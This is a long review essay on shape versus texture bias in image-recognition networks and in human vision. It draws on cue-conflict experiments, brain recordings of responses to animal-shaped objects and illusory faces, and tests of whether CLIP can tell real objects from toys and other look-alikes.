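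When the network was trained only on the repainted pictures, its top-ranked label was correct for 60.2 per cent of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1 per cent after training on the originals. Training on both collections together and then on the originals alone raised the figure to 76.7 per cent.

Geirhos and colleagues also reported that shape-based networks cope better with distorted images, but their results leave the cause uncertain. On a benchmark of 15 distortions, including noise, blur and fog, ordinary training gave an error score of 76.7, where lower is better. Training on both ordinary and repainted pictures gave 69.3, but training on repainted pictures alone gave 77.3. That last network presumably had the strongest preference for shape, yet it was no more robust overall than the ordinary one. It did better on noise but worse on several kinds of blur and on compressed images.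 The wider variety of training pictures may explain more of the improvement than a preference for shape does.

This training could make networks worse at classifying look-alikes. It rewards a network for answering "cow" whether the cow is covered in hide or in brush strokes, but a statue or toy cow differs from a real one largely in its surface. In the two-cue example, setting the weight on surface to zero would raise the cow-shaped mug's score for "animal" from 3.68 to 4.14. Experiments can test this prediction by showing animal-shaped objects to shape-trained networks. The training should help with the leopard-print sofa, which has an animal's surface but not its shape.

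### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the cue-conflict experiments. The textures also contain colours and pieces of shape, as when the texture comes from a picture full of bottles. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background too, so it covers far more of the image than the object does. People answered by clicking on icons, which show shapes, so anyone in doubt had a hint.

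They also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network might follow texture when the two cues conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, yet still recognise ordinary photographs well without it. To test reliance, they removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy.

The researchers used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles. A six-by-six grid also broke up the contours of parts, which they call local shape. A filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges reduced the texture, and conversion to greyscale removed the colour. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear".

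The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each viewer kept.

| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

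ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the images' texture was smoothed, and nearly three quarters when the images were cut into small tiles and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the small-tile shuffle, so the weakness isn't inherent in the network's design. MobileNetV3, a small network for mobile devices, remained very dependent on local shape despite its later training. Of the twelve networks tested, CLIP came closest to people on every measure except greyscale, where one other network was slightly closer.

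The study's title slightly overstates these results. By the team's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, so a network with no texture to use would probably do worse than the table suggests. Shuffling tiles also creates straight edges that no photograph contains. Some modern recipes train networks on pictures with patches missing, which may have prepared them for this test in particular. The experiment does show that ResNet-50 can recognise most ordinary objects with much less texture than they normally have. This is compatible with the earlier result, since some of the "texture" that networks followed in the cue-conflict images was local shape.

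People kept 96.5 per cent of their accuracy on the coarser shuffle, but this is not evidence about whether they use overall shape. A tile covering a ninth of a picture often contains a whole head or wheel, which is enough to tell a dog from a car.

The same problem limits what the experiment can show about look-alikes. Its categories are so different that almost any cue separates them. Removing colour barely affected people's performance because nobody needs colour to tell a cat from a truck. Someone comparing a Caesar's mushroom with an *Amanita muscaria* needs to see the warts on the cap, and the smoothing filter might well remove them. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing impaired networks for aerial and satellite pictures much more than networks for everyday photographs, and that removing colour impaired most of the networks for medical images. Networks trained to separate similar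 kinds may likewise depend on cues that hardly matter for the experiment's 16 categories.

### What a ratio leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people could recognise the shape and texture cues in the original images. The 1,280 images come from only 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources. Each of 88 people named the shape in some images and the texture in others. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

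This weakens the best-known human result in the dispute. People may have given shape answers 95.9 per cent of the time partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. Unrecognisable textures would also explain why people gave shape answers even when asked for the texture, which Geirhos and colleagues attributed to the extreme difficulty of ignoring shape.

Kim and colleagues' second objection is that the formula for shape bias ignores how many shapes and textures a network identifies overall. A network that identifies 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that identifies 80 per cent and 20 per cent. The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, even if it is no better at recognising shapes. The team found a case of this kind when they gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored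 in ResNets from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose.

The ratio of shape accuracy to the sum of shape and texture accuracy can be similar for people and networks even when people are far more accurate on both. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, people identified 87 per cent of shapes and 56 per cent of textures in images without shading or other depth cues, while five networks averaged 35 and 27 per cent. The ratio is 0.61 for people and 0.56 for the networks. The comparison is rough because the experimenters told people which cue to name but gave the networks no such instruction.

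Measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. Suppose a network's first choice for an image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", which is the image's shape. If "rabbit" isn't on the list of permitted answers, the scorer records "cat" and credits the network with identifying the shape. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained CNNs identified 20 per cent of shapes and 30 per cent of textures with a short list of answers, but 4 and 21 per cent with every category allowed. By the formula, the same networks' shape bias falls from 0.40 to 0.16.

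Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents each cue on its own. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten are categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten are categories that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Human agreement was much better, with a kappa of 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. The score depends on where the correct category comes in the network's full ranking. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity, and

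shape preference = shape sensitivity ÷ (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

so the ratio is still available, but a reader can also see the two numbers behind it.

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, which is almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues then compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. The more accurate versions tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes, greatly increased shape bias on the cue-conflict images. On the new test's images, it had no significant effect on preference and did not improve sensitivity to either cue. Reducing the precision of the ResNets lowered both sensitivities, as expected when a network gets worse.

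Part of the case for the new test is circular. Kim and colleagues count it in the test's favour that networks showed a stronger shape preference on it after training with methods meant to encourage the use of shape. This assumes that the methods worked, which a good test should be able to check. Their argument about recognisable cues and absolute scores doesn't depend on this assumption, and I find it hard to see how anyone could defend the old ratio as a measure of how well a network recognises shapes.

 

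However, the new test is less useful as a stand-in for look-alikes. It compares how well a network recognises clocks by their shape with how well it recognises strawberries by their surface, so the two cues never compete in one object, as they do in a cow-shaped mug. The cue-conflict images have faults, but they do contain that competition.

### The same pieces in a different order

A network could recognise local shapes, such as ears and paws, very well without registering how they fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The team made the pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each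 step, the generator calculated one correction to make the picture look more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant, and the team combined the two.

The collection has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network scores on a pair only if it names both animals correctly, so a network that relies only on the pieces and gives the same answer twice doesn't score. Random guessing would get about one pair in 81 right.

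Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks, the best of which approached human performance. ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and let each patch draw on information from any other. Two with the same basic design were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at about 76 and 75 per cent. The first, trained on category labels, got 17 pairs right, while the second, a SigLIP model trained on pictures with text, got 56. BagNets got between one and four pairs right, so the joins between neighbouring pieces are not enough to identify the right answer.

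Stylized training raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on this score, and adversarial training gave the same pattern. Networks trained in these ways had apparently learned to ignore texture without learning much about how parts fit together. Doshi and colleagues also removed the texture from the background of the cue-conflict images, leaving it only on the object. This raised shape bias across the 86 networks by about as much as stylized training had. The result supports Burgert and colleagues' complaint about the background, because the networks themselves had not changed.

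To see how a high-scoring network succeeds, the team restricted the exchange of information between patches in DINOv2, a transformer trained on pictures without labels. The score collapsed when each patch in the middle layers could draw only on patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when those near neighbours were blocked and the distant ones left available. In the last layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring network, the embeddings of a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces are no more alike than those of a wolf and an elephant made from different pieces. In ResNet-50, by contrast, shared pieces make the embeddings more alike in every layer.

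The two pictures in an anagram pair share their surfaces but differ in arrangement, whereas a cow and a cow-shaped mug share much of their arrangement but differ in surface. A network with a high score on anagram pairs may be useful for separating similar kinds whose parts differ in position or proportion, but the score gives no reason to expect that the network will reject a toy. All the pictures are paintings of animals, and the correct answer for a painted wolf is "wolf", which someone who wanted only real wolves would count as a false acceptance.

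### Changing what a network learns first

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the training pictures gradually to imitate how human sight matures, whereas the altered pictures in Stylized-ImageNet stay the same throughout training. A newborn's vision is blurred, nearly colourless and insensitive to faint contrasts. The team used decades of measurements to estimate how each of these limits relaxes between birth and age 25, then applied the limits to the training pictures in order of age. In one version, each pass through the training set represented two months of life. All tests used normal, sharp pictures.

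ResNet-50, trained in the ordinary way on 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. The version tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0 per cent. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the version tuned for shape reached 0.90. The share of images that received a shape answer also grew, so shape bias didn't rise merely because the networks had stopped recognising textures.

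Earlier work of this kind had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues trained networks with each limit separately and found that contrast mattered most, giving a shape bias of 0.73 compared with 0.41 for blur. They suggest that strong contrasts in a picture mostly come from the large structure of objects, so removing the faint ones takes away texture and leaves shape. The networks also gave fewer shape answers when the researchers shuffled the order of the same degraded pictures.

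The team chose their three versions partly by their shape bias on the cue-conflict images, so a different test, IllusionBench, provides stronger evidence. Its pictures show scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7 per cent of the pictures, a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet in 14.3 per cent, and the developmental version tuned for shape in 36.2 per cent. The developmental version also beat three chatbots that are now several generations old, the best of which, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 21.2 per cent.

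IllusionBench is related to accidental look-alikes, such as a face in an electrical socket, but a network scores well on it by naming the thing that isn't there. A network that names the hidden shape more often and the actual scene less often has become more human in one respect, and it may also have become easier to fool. Lu and colleagues also found that the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on images with severe noise, blur or bad weather. These gains are useful for a camera in the rain, but they don't show how the network would classify a clear photograph of a toy.

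Line drawings offer a simpler way to emphasise shape. Li, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Learning More by Seeing Less*, automatically converted training photographs to line drawings, then trained a small network on the drawings before training it on the colour originals. On STL-10, a collection with ten categories, this raised accuracy on colour photographs from 68.8 to 73.6 per cent. Starting with pictures in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso helped less, so a change of style alone doesn't explain the full benefit. On ImageNet, with a different network, accuracy rose only from 67.9 to 68.8 per cent.

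The order of training again made a difference. A network trained on photographs first and drawings second ended with only 13.4 per cent accuracy on photographs. Training on drawings first was more successful, but accuracy on drawings still fell from 62.6 per cent after the first stage to 29.5 per cent after the second. A network trained only on photographs recognised 16.7 per cent of drawings.

On the seven cue-conflict categories that also occur in STL-10, the network trained first on drawings gave more shape answers. This result is subject to the same problems as the cue-conflict test itself. Training on drawings also has the same drawback for look-alikes as training on repainted photographs, because the network learns to give a drawn cat and a real cat the same label. The second stage of training could teach it to separate them again, but only if they were labelled differently.

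Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, obtained a similar shift with an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and therefore picks up edges much more reliably than plain surfaces. They trained a network on the camera's recordings, then used its answers and the usual labels to train a second network on ordinary photographs. The second network moved most of the way toward human levels of shape bias. Its accuracy on normal photographs fell from 73.9 to 69.7 per cent, but its accuracy on greyscale photographs was 64.6 per cent, compared with 62.4 for ordinary training.

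Kihara and colleagues accept the distinction between preference and reliance and claim only that the preference has shifted. They also shuffled tiles, and their network lost accuracy faster than the ordinary one as the tiles got smaller, which suggests that it did rely more on shape. The network also tolerated large changes of hue, which helps under coloured lighting but would make it harder to distinguish two similar kinds that differ mainly in colour.

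### Children and distorted photographs

Adults recognise objects well under a wide range of distortions, while networks trained on standard ImageNet do badly. Researchers have narrowed this gap mainly by training networks on image collections many times larger. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, asked whether human robustness might also come from extensive experience, in this case a childhood full of distorted images.

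If the sheer quantity of experience explained human robustness, young children should be much less robust than adults, because they have seen far less. But Huber and colleagues conclude that children are "like small adults but unlike big deep neural networks". This makes the explanation less likely, and is consistent with Lu and colleagues' idea that the quality and order of early experience matter. Lu and colleagues also report cue-conflict results for 21 children aged four to six, whose shape bias averaged 88 per cent, already close to the adult level.

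Neither result measures how well children handle look-alikes. Recognising a real dog in a noisy picture is a different task from recognising that a toy dog in a clear picture is not a real one. A child who extends the word "dog" to things of the same shape could do very well with noisy pictures and still call the toy a dog.

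## Animal-shaped objects in human judgement, brain recordings and networks

Unlike a cue-conflict image, a cow-shaped mug has a correct classification, because it is an object. Bracci and colleagues compared people's judgements, their brain activity and two networks on 27 pictures, arranged in nine trios. People and networks mostly grouped the cow-shaped mug with the objects, while the part of the brain that specialises in recognising objects grouped it with the animals.

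### How to compare a brain with a network

People's judgements, brain scans and a network's scores are different kinds of data, so researchers can't compare them directly. Instead, they use representational similarity analysis. For each kind of data, they measure how different the responses to each pair of pictures are, then check whether the resulting tables of differences agree. In a scan, the response to a picture is a list of activity levels, one for each small block of brain tissue. The difference between two responses is 1 minus the correlation between their lists, so it is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for uncorrelated ones. A network's response is also a list of numbers, so the same calculation works.

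Suppose the pictures are a cow, a cow-shaped mug and an ordinary mug. The appearance model predicts that the cow-shaped mug goes with the cow, and the animacy model predicts that it goes with the ordinary mug. The last column of the table has made-up measurements from a brain region.

| Pair | Appearance model | Animacy model | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and cow-shaped mug | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
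| Cow and mug | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cow-shaped mug and mug | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The measurements correlate at 0.99 with the appearance model and −0.36 with the animacy model, so this region responds to the cow-shaped mug much as it does to a cow. Three pictures are too few to test the models, partly because with so few their predictions are largely opposite. The 27 pictures make 351 pairs, and the models correlate at only 0.07 across them, so real data can fit either model, both or neither.

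### Judgements, networks and visual cortex

Bracci and colleagues asked people to arrange the pictures on a screen with similar ones close together, and let them decide what counted as similar. The distances between pictures correlated at 0.66 with the animacy model and 0.41 with the appearance model. People evidently noticed both properties but gave more weight to what the objects were. Nobody had trained the two networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, specifically to separate animals from objects. Their last layers correlated at 0.73 and 0.55 with the animacy model and showed almost no correlation with the appearance model.

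The participants also saw each picture 48 times in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They answered the question about living animals in some runs and the one about appearance in others. The team focused on ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. Activity in the rear of the region fitted only the appearance model. Activity in the front fitted both models, but the appearance model fitted significantly better. The question people were answering made no detectable difference. Even when they were asked about living animals and the correct answer for the cow-shaped mug was "no", the region's activity was closer to its activity for animals.

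Duyck and colleagues describe this result more strongly than the original data support, saying that the cortex represents such objects as animals and not as something in between. Activity in the front part still distinguished animal-shaped objects from animals, though less well than it distinguished either group from ordinary objects. This part of the brain also carried more information about the animal than about the object. For example, its response to a duck-shaped kettle resembled its response to the duck more than to other animals, but did not reliably resemble its response to the ordinary kettle more than to other objects. In people's arrangements and in the networks, the duck-shaped kettle was linked to both the duck and the ordinary kettle.

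The participants' brains also produced their judgements, so these results don't show that the brain gets the answer wrong. Arranging pictures leaves plenty of time to think, and Bracci and colleagues suggest that a speeded task, such as finding a target among other pictures, might match activity in the cortex better. It is still puzzling that their search of the whole brain found no area where the animacy model fitted better than the appearance model.

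Nine trios are also a small sample of what people see. *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex* analysed brain responses to thousands of natural photographs and compared 15 properties, including animacy and size. None clearly dominated the wider region that includes ventral temporal cortex. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, found that visible animal features and the degree to which people perceive an animal as an agent each explained a separate part of how ventral temporal cortex arranges animals.

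### The first half-second

Functional MRI averages brain activity over seconds, so it can't show whether the response to a cow-shaped mug starts out animal-like or becomes so. Chen and colleagues showed the same pictures to 30 people while recording electrical activity from 128 scalp electrodes (EEG). They then trained a simple classifier to use the signal at each moment to tell which of two categories a person was looking at. Lower accuracy means the brain's responses to the two categories are more similar.

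The classifier's success at separating animals from ordinary objects first peaked about 104 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It separated animal-shaped objects from ordinary ones almost equally well, with a first peak at 108 milliseconds. But it was much worse at separating animal-shaped objects from animals for most of the period from 80 to 272 milliseconds. It also tended to confuse these two groups when the team trained it on eight trios and tested it on the ninth, so the effect doesn't depend on a few particular pictures.

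People's instructions affected only the later part of the signal. The appearance model continued to fit better when people were judging appearance, but the two models ended up fitting equally well when people were judging whether the picture showed a living animal. Even then, the signal never clearly grouped the cow-shaped mug with the objects.

In the task about living animals, people nevertheless answered correctly about 93.4 per cent of the time for animal-shaped objects, 95.4 per cent for animals and 97.1 per cent for ordinary objects. The experiment recorded answers only after the picture had disappeared, so the quickest ones are missing. The recorded answers took about 700 milliseconds on average, but the analysis of the brain signal stops at 500. The analysis therefore covers the first impression and perhaps the start of a correction, while most of the decisions came later.

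The early start of the bias also rules out a lack of recurrence as the reason the networks don't show it. In recurrence, later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones, whereas in VGG-19 and GoogLeNet signals pass only once from the first layer to the last. A response that depended on recurrence should build up gradually, but Chen and colleagues found the animal-like response in the earliest responses that distinguished the categories.

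### Illusory faces

The brain's response to accidental look-alikes is weaker and fades faster. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, used 32 photographs of objects in which people see a face, 32 of similar objects without one, and 32 of human faces. People rated how easily they could see a face in each picture from 0 to 10, and the three groups averaged 6.3, 0.7 and 10.0. Other participants viewed the pictures in an MRI scanner or during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity with timing as fine as EEG's.

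About 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the brain's response to illusory faces was more face-like than its response to the matched objects. By about 250 milliseconds, the brain grouped illusory faces with ordinary objects. In the scanner, activity in two areas that specialise in faces distinguished illusory faces from the matched objects, but activity in an object area and a scene area did not.

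Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, reanalysed these recordings with two models, one that grouped illusory faces with real faces and one that grouped them with objects. The face model's fit peaked at 0.08 after 165 milliseconds, and the object model's fit peaked at 0.20 after 255 milliseconds. Illusory faces therefore never became mainly face-like, whereas animal-shaped objects were mainly animal-like from the start. One likely reason is that the maker of a cow-shaped mug gives it eyes, a mouth and limbs, while an electrical socket has only a few marks in roughly the right places.

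Wardle and colleagues point out that people still see the face well after 250 milliseconds. The way the brain signal groups a picture therefore does not directly show what someone sees, and this also applies to the cow-shaped mug.

### Which training gives a network the bias

Duyck and colleagues tried to reproduce the cortex's animal bias in a network by changing one thing at a time. They started with AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012 that was already trained on ImageNet's categories. They gave it a new last layer with two outputs and trained only the last two layers. They trained one copy to group animal-shaped objects with animals and another to group them with ordinary objects. Other versions were trained on different pictures or had a different design. The team tested all of them on 99 new pictures, 33 each of animals, animal-shaped objects and ordinary objects.

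The table gives the correlation of each network's last layer with each of the two models. For CLIP, the layer is the last one in the image encoder.

| Network | Appearance model | Animacy model |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Further trained, animal-shaped objects labelled as animals | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Further trained, animal-shaped objects labelled as objects | 0.13 | 0.70 |
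| Further trained on animals and ordinary objects only | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Further trained on faces, bodies and objects | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Trained on Stylized-ImageNet's repainted photographs | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Trained on everyday categories (Ecoset) | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| AlexNet with recurrence added | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| CLIP | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Only the copy that had learned to label animal-shaped objects as animals had the bias. It also correlated best with the front part of ventral temporal cortex, at 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the copy given the opposite labels and 0.08 for the original AlexNet. The organisers of the 2024 Brain-Score competition, which compares networks with brain data, ran a wide range of other networks on the pictures, and these consistently grouped the animal-shaped objects with ordinary ones.

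The score of 0.57 comes from a network with two outputs, which responds to each picture with a list of two numbers. The correlation between two such lists can only be 1 or −1, so the table of differences records nothing but which side each picture fell on. A network that sorted all 99 pictures as it had been trained to would score 1, so this copy must have made a fair number of mistakes. The next-to-last layer, which has many more units, showed the same trend with smaller effects, and so did a second network design.

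It's hardly surprising that a network learned the categories it was trained on. Duyck and colleagues reply that it also had to sort new pictures, and that a better match with the brain wasn't guaranteed. This is fair, but the failures are more informative. The version trained only on animals and ordinary objects was never taught where a cow-shaped mug belonged, and it put most of the animal-shaped objects with the objects. Learning "animal" from labels doesn't by itself make a network classify things that look like animals as animals.

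Training on the repainted photographs, which favour shape over surface, barely moved animal-shaped objects closer to animals. On a scale where the average difference between two pictures is 1, their distance from animals was 1.17, compared with 1.18 in the original network. The two-cue classifier would have moved toward "animal" because its imaginary mug had only an animal's outline. A real cow-shaped mug also has a handle and a rim, so a network that relies on shape can still recognise it as a mug. The result fits with how little stylized training helped networks with visual anagrams.

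Training on faces and bodies didn't produce the bias either, although animal-shaped objects usually have both a face and a body. *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space* reports consistent evidence from the human brain, where responses to faces and bodies align in time with animal taxonomy but not with animacy.

CLIP placed the animal-shaped objects equally far from animals and from ordinary objects. This could mean that its embedding was ambiguous between the two categories, or that it encoded both the animal and the object, as a caption for such a picture often would. A captioning system built on CLIP described the cow-shaped mug as a coffee cup "with a cow on it". It mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of the original nine, but recognised only four as animal-shaped objects. One caption described a large owl sitting on a table, a clear false acceptance.

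A weaker bias can develop without direct training, as it does for illusory faces. Gupta and Dobs trained five networks of the same design on different combinations of face and object tasks, none of which used pictures chosen for their illusory faces. The networks that learned to name objects represented illusory faces as partly face-like. Their correlation with a model that groups illusory faces with faces reached 0.31 after training on objects alone and 0.25 after training on both objects and individual faces, but it never exceeded 0.12 in a network that learned only to tell faces apart. Only the network trained on both tasks relied particularly on the "eyes" when it classified an illusory face as a face. In all five networks, however, the later layers grouped illusory faces more strongly with objects, so these results don't explain the much stronger bias for animal-shaped objects.

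### Whether rewards could teach the bias

Duyck and colleagues suggest that people acquire the bias in childhood, by encountering animal-shaped objects and "being rewarded during development for considering such objects as animal-like". Infants often know a toy cow before they see a real one. If so, feedback would be one source of people's reliance on appearance, the opposite of what we would expect from the hypothesis about learning from consequences.

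The experiment supports only part of this account. It shows that a network can acquire the bias from labels, but it involved no rewards. A parent who smiles when a child calls a toy "cow" is in effect supplying a label that groups the toy with real cows. Trying to feed the toy would show the child a difference between them, although in pretend play the feeding may appear to work. So a child could receive plenty of feedback about animal-shaped objects and learn either to group them with animals or to separate them, depending on which outcomes mattered.

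Evolution might also explain the similar brain responses. Bracci and colleagues argue that it is better to mistake a bush for a lion than a lion for a bush. As with the mushrooms, the difference in harm justifies acting on weak evidence of danger, but a brain could do that without responding similarly to bushes and lions. The argument is stronger if telling them apart takes time, because someone facing a lion can't wait.

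Duyck and colleagues consider childhood learning more likely, because experience has a large effect on the brain's response to faces, but they accept that their results fit both accounts. They note that mere exposure, without labels or rewards, might be enough. Studies of infants and other primates could help to decide. Wardle and colleagues mention that macaques also see illusory faces. Macaques haven't been rewarded for naming toys, so at least the weaker bias doesn't seem to require that kind of teaching.

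### What the networks' correct answer rests on

VGG-19 and GoogLeNet grouped the cow-shaped mug correctly, but this doesn't show that they had learned what a mug is. The animacy model fitted better than the appearance model in every layer of both networks, including the first ones, which respond to small patches of the picture. These early layers can't represent what a mug is for, so simpler resemblances must explain at least some of the grouping.

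The pictures contain such resemblances; the cow-shaped mug, for example, is made of the same material as the ordinary one. When Bracci and colleagues compared raw pixels, an animal-shaped object resembled its ordinary counterpart more than it resembled the other objects, but it didn't resemble its matching animal any more than it resembled the other animals. The first area of visual cortex showed the same pattern and fitted neither of the two general models. All the pictures were grey, so colour can't be responsible. Fine texture alone is also an unlikely explanation, given the results for the repainted photographs. The remaining possible explanations are smooth contours, handles, rims and the general look of manufactured things.

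Every living animal in the set has an animal's surface and every animal-shaped object has a manufactured one, so a viewer who judged only by material would get all 27 pictures right. Testing whether a viewer relies on material or recognizes what is alive would require other objects, such as a stuffed cow, which has a real hide but isn't alive, or a sheep in a knitted coat, which is alive under a manufactured surface. A network that relied on material would get both wrong. People may well use the same cue, because a ceramic glaze is excellent evidence that something isn't alive, but they can also say what would change their minds.

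Boger and Firestone controlled surface cues much more tightly in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like an animal in one orientation and an object in another, such as a dog that looks like a boot after a quarter turn. The other pairs were a duck and an aeroplane, an elephant and a sofa, a sheep and a car, a rabbit and a pair of shoes, and a horse and a boat. Both versions contain the same pixels, so they can't differ in texture, curvature or contrast.

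In a memory test, people saw five of these pictures for a second and, after a three-second gap, had to spot which one had changed. They did 3.7 percentage points better when an animal had replaced an object or the reverse, and this advantage was 4.7 points when the researchers repeated the experiment without first showing people the names. In a search task, people found a target 108 milliseconds faster when it was an animal among objects or an object among animals, and 124 milliseconds faster in the repetition. Blank silhouettes of the pictures produced no advantage in 145 people, which makes differences in orientation or proportions an unlikely explanation. Written names produced no advantage either.

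Bracci and colleagues thought that speeded tasks, such as search, might match responses in the cortex. Here, looking like an animal did affect people's attention, even though the task didn't require them to notice it. However, the pictures that looked like animals also depicted animals, so the experiments separate animal appearance from simpler visual features but not from being an animal. The cow-shaped mug was meant to separate those two. Boger and Firestone also concede that people might have responded to the difference between natural and manufactured things.

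The experiments tested only people, but the same method could show what the networks rely on. If a network grouped the dog picture with animals, and grouped the same picture with boots when it was turned, its answer couldn't come from texture alone. A stricter test would use a picture that shows a cow one way up and a cow-shaped mug the other. A network that still told them apart would have to use the arrangement of the parts, because the surface would be the same in both.

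## Telling real objects from toys, statues and drawings in vision-language models

A glazed surface is good evidence that a cow isn't alive, but an image search or a chatbot must also connect that evidence with a word such as "real" or "toy". The most direct test of this has been on CLIP, which placed animal-shaped objects midway between animals and ordinary objects. Its embeddings separate real things from imitations fairly well, and much of the difficulty is in using words to retrieve that distinction.

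### Asking CLIP in words

Cohen and colleagues collected about 1,200 pictures, roughly 500 of real things and 700 of look-alikes, in a dataset called RoLA (Real or LookAlike). It covers twelve kinds of animal, plus bikes, cars, houses and aeroplanes. The look-alikes are toys, sculptures, drawings and accidental resemblances. The team varied the look-alikes' material, colour and lighting. For example, they included alligator statues in several colours and finishes so that no single colour would identify a statue.

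For each picture, CLIP chose between a description of a real object and a description of a look-alike. Both named the right category, so the test measured only how well CLIP separated real objects from look-alikes. The best pair was "A photo of a real dog" and "An image of an object that looks like a dog" (with the category's name in place of "dog"), which gave 81 per cent accuracy. Answering "look-alike" every time would score about 58 per cent, the share of look-alikes in the set. Some wordings scored barely higher than that, such as those with "A photo of a dog pareidolia" as the second description, which gave 59 per cent.

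One likely reason is that CLIP picks whichever description matches better, even if neither matches well. Few people caption a picture "an object that looks like a dog", so a toy dog may match "a photo of a real dog" more closely only because the alternative is so oddly worded. Chen and colleagues found a clear case of this in their test of illusory faces. The fifth and last option in the test was "none of the above", which describes nothing a picture could resemble. The version of CLIP that Cohen and colleagues used labelled 19 per cent of the illusory faces "human", but 86 per cent of the same pictures after Chen's team shuffled their tiles. When Chen's team used four descriptions per category, including concrete ones for the last option such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face", the figures became 36 per cent for the intact pictures and 22 per cent for the shuffled ones.

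### The direction from real to look-alike

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the distinction in the embeddings themselves. For each category, they averaged the embeddings of the look-alikes, averaged those of the real things, and subtracted:

difference for a category = mean of its look-alikes − mean of its real things

To test CLIP on horses, the researchers averaged the differences for the other 15 categories, using 830 of the pictures. They call the resulting list of 512 numbers the real/look-alike direction.

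Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and there were only two other categories.

| Category | Mean of real things | Mean of look-alikes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.5) | (−0.1, 0.4) |
| Cars | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.4) |
| Average | | | (0, 0.4) |

The first number moves in opposite directions for dogs and cars, so it cancels out. The second rises for both, so it remains. A new picture's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number of the direction. A real horse at (1, 0.1) scores 0.04 and a toy horse at (0.95, 0.3) scores 0.12, so any threshold between the two scores separates them, even though no horses were used to compute the direction.

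The direction can also correct the descriptions. Say that "a real horse" has the embedding (1, 0) and "looks like a horse" has (0.8, 0.6). The toy horse matches the first at 0.95 and the second at 0.94, so CLIP wrongly calls it real. Cohen and colleagues shift each description by a step size α:

shifted description = (1 − α) × description ± α × direction

The sign is plus for the look-alike description and minus for the real one. With α at 0.3, the real description becomes (0.7, −0.12) and the look-alike description becomes (0.56, 0.54). The toy now matches the real description at 0.63 and the look-alike one at 0.69, so CLIP classifies it as a look-alike. The real horse matches them at 0.69 and 0.61, so CLIP still classifies it as real.

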